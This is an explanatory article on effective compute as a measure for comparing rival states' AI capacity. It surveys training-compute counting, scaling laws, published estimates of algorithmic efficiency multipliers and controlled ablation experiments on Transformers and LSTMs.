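# Effective compute as a measure of rival states' AI capacity

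## What effective compute is and why rival states might count it

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer's algorithms and data turn that computation into performance. Machine-learning researchers devised it to describe progress in their field over time. Rival states could use it as the naval treaties of the 1920s used tonnage, to set one number for each side and a ratio between them.

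Suppose that State A and State B own the same number of identical AI chips and run them for the same number of hours. Engineers in State A use ordinary published methods, while engineers in State B have found methods that reach the same results with a third of the computation. State B can therefore train three models of a given quality while State A trains one, or it can put all its chips into a single model that State A cannot match. Counting chips would miss this advantage. Effective compute includes the factor of three, but inspectors cannot determine that factor by examining the chips, and it is hard to establish well enough to compare two rivals.

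### Counting training compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, and a thousand would perform 1.9 × 10²³. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

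An outsider who knows how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on can also estimate its training compute. The rule of thumb, which *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) gives in its simplest form, is that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and roughly four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust that parameter.

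The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers include examples of both methods. One, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The guidelines give its training compute as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the product of the parameters and tokens. Another example uses 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to calculate 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers may use either method as long as they document it, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Having two independent methods helps an inspector considerably, because a false declaration has to be consistent with both.

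There is also disagreement about what the raw count should include. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run on text, while a recital of the EU's AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler consider the exact counting method not critical because training compute grows about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to catch the largest models, but less reassuring for two states near parity, where a 30 percent discrepancy could decide which is ahead.

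### From a performance curve to a multiplier

Developers track the performance of a language model by its loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the basic relationship as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is small, so that very large increases in compute buy modest reductions in loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which used a version without the floor, put it at about 0.054. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12 percent. The formula is a fit to experiments over a limited range, and different experimental settings give different slopes.

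The curve should show a method's best result at each level of compute, because a developer can waste compute on a model too large or too small for its data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) shows how to draw it. The researchers trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each size at four different training lengths, and then found which size gave the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.

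A better method shifts this curve by reaching the same loss with less compute. If the new method at compute C matches the older method, called the reference method, at compute m × C, then m is the efficiency multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is the training compute times this multiplier, which is the amount the reference method would have needed for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, describe an algorithm as two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. They calculate that, with no change in hardware, adopting the 2022 study's balance between model size and data instead of the balance researchers had favoured before cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

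Suppose State A and State B each use 10²⁵ FLOP for their largest training run. State A uses the reference method, so its multiplier is 1 and its effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. State B has a multiplier of 3, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To match that, State A would have to run three times as many chips, or run its chips for three times as long. With the exponent above, State B's threefold advantage lowers the loss by about 6 percent, which does not make its model three times as capable. The ratio of effective compute does not measure how much a 6 percent lower loss improves the model's ability to write code or design weapons.

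The figure of 3 × 10²⁵ is also meaningless without a stated reference method and measure of performance. Heim and Koessler therefore name both, as in four times the effective compute "relative to GPT-4 test loss". The simple multiplication also assumes that the multiplier is the same for small and large training runs, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

Some writers use a broader multiplier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei includes gains from new chips and from better use of existing ones. In his example, a twofold "compute multiplier" lets a developer solve 40 percent of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. When compute is measured in FLOP, these hardware gains belong in the FLOP count rather than the multiplier, because a faster chip performs more operations without reducing the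 number that a given result requires. Two negotiators who mixed the definitions would count the same improvement twice. Amodei also observes that companies respond to such gains by spending more, since a stronger model is worth so much to them, so on this view State B will not leave two thirds of its chips idle.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The idea of effective compute goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. In their main experiment, they retrained networks developed after AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set a record in 2012. They counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet.

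Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. This progress is observable because the earlier and later training runs both exist and anyone with the code can repeat them. The result still depends on choices such as when to stop training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the factor would have been 30 if its developers had stopped there.

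"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" defines effective compute in terms of how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to the capabilities of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. The multiplier is the efficiency of 2018 methods relative to that hypothetical effort. Training compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency at AlexNet's level grew 25-fold, so the paper multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

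Hernandez and Brown rightly called this part of their work more speculative than the rest. The 300,000 figure is for the largest training runs of 2018, while the 25 reflects how much less compute it took by then to repeat a 2012 result. The first published estimate therefore used progress in catching up to an old result as a proxy for frontier progress, which is how fast better methods raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of training compute. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low a figure for frontier progress, because a method that first creates a capability may save far more compute than later refinements do. They guessed that the game-playing system DQN, if simply scaled up, could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute or more to play Go at AlphaGo's level.

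Measuring frontier progress requires a guess at what the old methods would have achieved with the new compute budget, because nobody carried out that run. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped the idea because the answer was unobservable. Records of released models are not much help either. As an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter points out, they do not show what GPT-4 would have become with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Researchers usually train small models with the old method instead, fit a curve to the results and extend it to budgets that nobody tried.

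*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* raises the question of whether the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 algorithms equals the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 algorithms. These two kinds of progress are equal if the two performance curves run parallel, with the same horizontal distance between them everywhere. If the curves are not parallel, scaling the old method up and scaling the new one down give different multipliers, and there is little reliable experimental evidence on how different.

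Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, widens the gap between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can bring a much smaller run close to the same capability, but, as Epoch AI notes, it does not let a new run of 10²⁵ FLOP exceed that capability. A state that follows closely behind a leader could therefore show very fast catch-up progress while still depending on the leader's models. Catch-up progress is the right quantity for judging how soon many actors will have a given capability, and the best-known estimate of it is Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute required halves about every eight months. Comparing two states at the frontier requires the frontier multiplier, which nobody can observe directly.

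### Why count it at all

Raw training compute is hard to give up as a measure because it is practical. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a third party, such as the data centre's owner, can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. But it doesn't measure how skilfully the developer uses that compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists algorithmic progress among the factors that change how much compute should worry an inspector.

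Chip counts leave out differences in algorithms, which could be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China, or about three times as many for the United States. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan describes Chinese laboratories that make up for scarce chips with algorithmic and engineering solutions. If those solutions let China get three times as much from each chip as American methods do, the two totals would be nearly equal. The gap would be wider than the chip counts suggest if American laboratories had the better methods. This calculation treats all chips as alike, although CSIS says the American ones are faster. National totals, whether effective or raw, also don't show how chips are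 distributed among laboratories, and CSIS considers the decisive question to be whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one laboratory to match the American leaders.

Governments ultimately care about capability, but it is hard to measure directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states a preference for limiting training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but it limits FLOP instead. Heim and Koessler describe three problems with capability tests: results vary widely with small changes in the wording of a question, the absence of an ability is hard to prove, and a developer can deliberately build a model to do badly. Tests also come too late to stop a training run that should never have begun.

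Effective compute seems to be a compromise between the two, since it starts from a number that inspectors can check and corrects it for skill. But the correction depends on a measure of performance, which brings back the problems of testing. A multiplier based on loss is fairly smooth and robust but is a poor measure of what a model can do in the world. Practical tests measure that more closely but are easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler concede that a standardised version of effective compute might one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they recommend against using it in regulation for now. They were writing about regulators, who can compel a company to disclose its records, whereas rival governments have no such power over each other. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further, denying that AI has any equivalent of naval tonnage.

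Effective compute can answer that objection only if the multiplier meets three requirements. It must be measurable, so that competent teams with the same evidence arrive at similar figures. It must also be comparable between states, so that it reflects differences in their skill. The statistical model of Ho and colleagues does not meet this requirement, because it makes efficiency depend on the calendar year alone. Epoch AI acknowledges in an essay that such a model treats every laboratory as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The model would assign two rivals the same multiplier, so the ratio of their effective compute would be the same as the ratio of their raw compute. Finally, both governments must accept the multiplier, and its being correct does not guarantee that they will. Under a common limit on effective compute, a low multiplier leaves a state more room for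 raw computation, so each side has a reason to understate its own, and the evidence needed to check it lies in the methods that its laboratories guard most closely.

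## Estimating the efficiency multiplier from released models

Developers do not publish an efficiency multiplier when they release a model, so outsiders have to infer one from the release date, an estimate of the training compute and some measure of performance. The compute estimates and performance measures are often poor because, as Epoch AI notes in its essay, developers often keep the training compute secret and most tests become too easy too quickly to track progress over a long period.

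Researchers have estimated the multiplier in two ways. Some pick a level of performance and track how little compute later developers needed to reach it. Others fit an equation to many models at once. Both produce a yearly rate. A rate of 3× means that a developer needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier to get the same result. The central estimates range from below 2× to about 60×.

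### Following one level of performance

In the oldest example, Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. They retrained the networks themselves, so they did not have to estimate the compute. Few outsiders could do the same with current language models, because retraining them costs too much and developers rarely release the full training details.

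*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead uses published figures for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a score of 30, for example, he listed every model that scored at least 30 in order of release, and kept those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. Five models remained, released between December 2024 and September 2025. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, which showed compute falling by a factor of about 17 a year.

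He repeated this at intervals of five points and got twelve slopes, with a median of 16× a year. He also took a weighted mean of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement. This gave 57×, which he rounded to 60× for his title.

The individual slopes run from about 2× at a score of 50, where only two models define the line, to about 30,000× at a score of 45. Scher gave the line at 50 no weight but gave the line at 45 about as much weight as most of the others. Without the line at 45, the same weights would have produced about 25×, so it more than doubles the headline figure.

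The line at 45 starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody had found a way to reduce compute tenfold in that week. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound over a year to 5¹², or roughly 244 million-fold.

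Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's result depended mainly on Grok 3 and on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Many people in the field believe that their developers made up for poor efficiency by using more compute. Catching up with an inefficient developer is easier than catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Shah wanted a separate figure for each. When Scher reran the calculation without the two models, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about what drove the result, although he thought the mean had fallen a lot for the removal of two models.

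The rerun does not address Shah's other objections. Developers may tune later models more closely to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which use more compute when they answer (inference compute). Scher's own check on his result illustrates this last problem. He compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model got better results with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute instead of 8.6 × 10²⁴, an elevenfold saving that corresponds to about 47× a year. But it also generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, so additional inference compute offset some of the saving in training.

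Shah and Scher did not ultimately disagree by much. Shah agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress, and Scher's overall judgement was 20×, well below his headline estimate, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. Both made a forecast based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher expected that a year later the lowest training compute of any model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah expected about 3 × 10²³, a thirteenfold reduction, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah added that such a test would tend to overstate real catch-up progress. Both forecasts fell due on 29 September 2026. Scoring them fairly would require the version of the index that gave DeepSeek's model its 65.9, and Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

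### Effective parameters and effective data

Scher's twelve slopes show how much the estimate depends on the level a researcher picks. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes how Erdil and Besiroglu avoided this choice in their work on image recognition. They fitted a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with scale, to all their models at once and calculated the rate of progress from its parameters. This in effect averages over the possible levels, but it takes a lot of data and assumes a particular formula that is unlikely to be exactly right. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet halves every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, compared with Hernandez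 and Brown's 1.7× on the same dataset.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2024, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and added two efficiency factors:

L = L∞ + A / (q_N · N)^α + B / (q_D · D)^β

L∞ is again the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. The factors q_N and q_D measure how much use developers get out of each parameter and each token of data, respectively. The products q_N · N and q_D · D are the effective parameters and effective data. Both q_N and q_D equal 1 in a reference year and then grow at constant rates.

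Suppose some years later q_N has reached 1.5 and q_D has reached 2. A developer can then match the old loss with two thirds of the parameters and half the tokens. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, it falls to a third of its old value, and the efficiency multiplier is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for the constants and growth rates that best reproduced the recorded losses. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year, which most writers round to 3×, with an interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. The interval depends heavily on the data. Using an updated dataset, Epoch AI now gives 1.5× to 64× around the same central estimate. The split between the two factors is even less certain. Most of the progress appeared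 to come from better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that finding. Those changes affected the total less.

The formula assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date, which can also distort the estimated rate of progress. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so scale and the quality of the methods are probably related.

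Laboratories with the best methods may also use the most data. A researcher who fits the formula will then attribute to data the part of their low losses that is due to methods. This overestimates the benefit of more data and leaves less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, so the estimated rate of progress will be too low. If laboratories with better methods instead use less data, because they can stay ahead without a huge training set, the researcher will underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate the rate of progress.

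Whitfill does not know which pattern is more common, but he has one piece of evidence for an overestimate. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data, while the 2024 study's fit gave about 0.04. Because the formula for the rate of progress divides by β, a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. This rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so if the correction held for the whole estimate, dividing the rate by nine would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

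The ninefold figure is the extreme case. Whitfill calls it a first pass and derives it only for data, not parameters. The two values of β could also differ for other reasons, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill then tested the size of the bias on artificial data, keeping the dataset sizes and dates of the 2024 study and setting true progress at 45 percent a year. The estimate was 16.5 percent when laboratories with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 percent when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

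Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, concedes in his essay for Epoch AI that the objection may be devastating. He still believes that efficiency improves several times over each year, partly because of cases that don't depend on the formula. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 (2020) but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute GPT-3 would have needed to do as well, and gets a rate of 2× to 5× a year. This is only one pair of models on one test, but the result is hard to reconcile with a rate near 1.1×.

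### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, and individual benchmarks soon stop being useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

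Ho, Denain and colleagues then relate capability to training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the logarithm of the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by Δb / k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

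Compute and methods have improved together, so it is hard to separate their contributions by looking at all models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models, where the developer used the same algorithms and data for every size. This also guards against the bias Whitfill described in estimating k, because the quality of the methods does not vary within a family. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. With this k, and excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The yearly rate is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6×.

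The three families give very different answers when taken separately:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k raises the estimated rate in two ways. If compute contributed little to the rise in capability, better methods must have contributed more, so b rises faster. Dividing by a low k then raises the rate further. The result is so sensitive to rounding that the rounded figures for Llama 3.1 give 28× instead of the published 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues cannot explain why Llama 3.1 has such a low k and are suspicious of the result, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it. Scher considers twelve models from three families too few to support an estimate. His own method uses more models, although several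 of his lines have only a handful of points.

Other reasonable choices change the estimate just as much. When Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute, not just from families, k rose to 0.22 and the rate fell to 2.7×, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. They expected this k to be too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the methods' benefit is attributed to compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×. When they drew lines at fixed levels of capability, as Scher later did, they got a median of 10× and individual results from 2× to 400×. All these figures come from the same collection of benchmark scores. The method also assumes that better algorithms and data help small and large training runs equally, which controlled experiments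 call into question.

The Rosetta Stone equation is especially useful for comparing rivals because it gives every model its own b. Dividing the difference between two models' values of b by k gives the logarithm of the ratio between their multipliers. GPT-5 scored 0.14 higher than Grok 4 on the capability scale. With k at 0.168, that difference is equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute, and GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4. Its multiplier would therefore be about 11 times that of Grok 4, although two American companies released the models within about a month of each other. The estimates of training compute are too rough to make that figure precise. But differences between laboratories in one country can evidently be as large as a year of progress, so the average rate for the field is a poor substitute for a particular laboratory's multiplier.

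Small errors in measuring capability also become large errors in the multiplier. To check whether developers were tuning models to well-known tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they do not. Models scored 0.12 higher on the capability scale when judged by the reported benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, but an error of that size would double a model's apparent multiplier. A single scale hides specialisation too. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. If two states' laboratories specialised in different tasks, each state could choose benchmarks on which its own multiplier was higher.

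### How the yearly rates compare

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho puts the current rate at about 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The figure is a judgement, since it is meant to cover all training, including post-training, for which there is too little public data to calculate a trend. Ho notes that 10× a year would imply about a million-fold improvement in training efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. That seems too much for the differences in their algorithms, and he suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, written partly in response to Ho, holds data and model size fixed and finds only about 1.6× a year.

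Prices offer separate evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, which fell by 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the paper uses only open models, which removes some of the effects of competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves about 3× a year. The result agrees with the 2024 estimate but is weaker support for it than it appears, because the price of running a model reflects inference compute. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, without making training more efficient.

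In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli pools four estimates. He gives half the weight to the inference prices and divides the rest equally among the 2024 language-model study, Erdil and Besiroglu's result for images, and an experimental estimate of the gains that do not depend on scale. The average is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5× a year, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Inference efficiency is the right quantity for Tadepalli because he wants to know how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips. The heavy weight on prices is a drawback for comparing training capacity. He also finds that estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude across sources.

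Documents written for policymakers report different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. *The Closing Window* also notes that as efficiency improves, a limit on training compute has to fall to keep blocking the same capability. Over two years, the limit would have to fall ninefold at 3× a year and 3,600-fold at 60×.

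Two differences in coverage explain some of the disagreement. Estimates based mainly on pretraining tend to be lower than those that include gains from post-training. Estimates of catch-up progress also tend to be higher if they include models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Some intervals in the table below express statistical error, some a person's confidence, and some only the spread between alternative calculations. The table also includes a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Epoch AI lists among the statistical estimates.

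| Estimate | Yearly rate | Interval or range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 1.7× | none given | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | about 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%); 1.5× to 64× with updated data | First large training run of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | Mostly the first large training run |
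| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1× to 50× across the three Llama families | Benchmark capability, without distilled models |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | Benchmark capability, with compute and release date fitted together |
| Scher, in MIRI's analysis | 16× (median); 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 30,000× across levels | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, with gains from post-training |
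| Scher's overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | Catch-up progress, recent years and the year ahead |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%), for one science benchmark | Inference, from the prices of open models |
| Ho's judgement for Epoch AI (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | All training, including post-training |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× (95%) | Pool of four estimates, half of it inference prices |

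## Estimating the multiplier by controlled experiment

An experimenter can separate the effect of a better method from that of a larger budget by training two models that differ only in method, whereas researchers who work from released models have to separate the two effects after the fact. The experiment avoids the selection problem that Whitfill describes, because the experimenter decides which method runs at which scale.

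The experiment is usually an ablation. The experimenter takes a modern training method, replaces one component with its predecessor, retrains the model and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If the modern version reaches the chosen loss with 10¹⁵ FLOP and the altered version needs 1.5 × 10¹⁵, the newer component has an efficiency multiplier of 1.5. Repeating a frontier training run dozens of times is too expensive, so nearly all the evidence comes from small models.

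### Taking a modern model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports the most detailed ablations. They wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. They tested variants of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They trained each variant at several learning rates (the size of the step by which training adjusts the parameters) and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

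Most of the changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula each unit in the network applies to its input, gave 1.17×. A newer way of encoding the position of each token in the text gave 1.44×, and newer schedules for lowering the learning rate gave less than 1.05×. The two largest gains came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range (1.87×) and replacing an older optimizer with AdamW (1.67×). An optimizer is the rule that uses the model's errors to adjust its parameters.

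Multiplying the gains measured for individual components overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the newer components reversed at once. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They found the same pattern with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They attribute the gap to components of the same period working well together, so that an old component hurts a modern model more than it hurt the models it was designed for.

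An analyst who multiplied the published gains from a rival's known improvements would therefore overestimate the laboratory's multiplier, by nearly a factor of three in this example. The measured totals are not very firm either. Gundlach and colleagues get 1.33× and 7.9× from smooth curves fitted to many runs, but 2.7× and 5.9× if they read the compute off individual training runs.

### A multiplier that changes with compute

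An overall gain of 7.9× is far below 22,000×. To look for the rest of the gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters respectively. They put the floor of the loss at 1.9. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as efficient at a harder threshold, 2.5 above the floor. Both comparisons used the same two methods, and only the amount of compute changed.

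Because the multiplier can vary with scale, it is defined as a function of compute, f(C). The newer method needs compute C / f(C) to perform as well as the older method does with compute C. If f(C) is the same at every scale, one small experiment is enough to find it. If f(C) changes with C, a multiplier measured on small models can be badly wrong for large ones.

The fitted curves show where the change comes from:

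LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal, with the LSTM at C and the Transformer at C / f(C), gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ k · C^0.28

where k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute thus raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.9. An LSTM needs roughly 100 times as much compute to get from the easier threshold to the harder one, which should raise the multiplier by about 3.6, and 7.9 × 3.6 is close to the measured 29.

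The other change whose effect depended strongly on scale was the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from published scaling laws rather than by experiment. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 near 10¹⁹ and about 7 at 10²³. Developers lost little by using the old balance until their training runs became very large.

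Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. Because multipliers compound, they calculate each invention's share on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer and the corrected balance together account for 88 percent of the gain on that scale, or about 1,270×. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of 1.33× from the small components and an assumed 2× from mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of a model's sub-networks.

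The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, which is still widely quoted. The lower total equals about 2.1× a year. It also leaves a gap of about 6.5× between the experiments and the 22,000× they were meant to explain. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and many small, untested innovations could each explain part of that gap.

The gains are much smaller for a developer whose compute budget does not grow. At the scale of the easier threshold, about 10¹⁵ FLOP for the Transformer, the experiments give a gain of 7.9×, and mixture of experts multiplies that by 2. The total is about 16× over eleven years, or 1.3× a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison with figures from the paper's first version. Along the compute frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling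 about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Two states with the same methods but different compute budgets would therefore have different multipliers.

### Gains that survive at small scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, set out to test whether a method helps small developers, which matters for controls on AI chips. They divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They added improvements to two small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The multiplier is the number of training steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model needed. A value below 1 means the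 change made training less efficient.

| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

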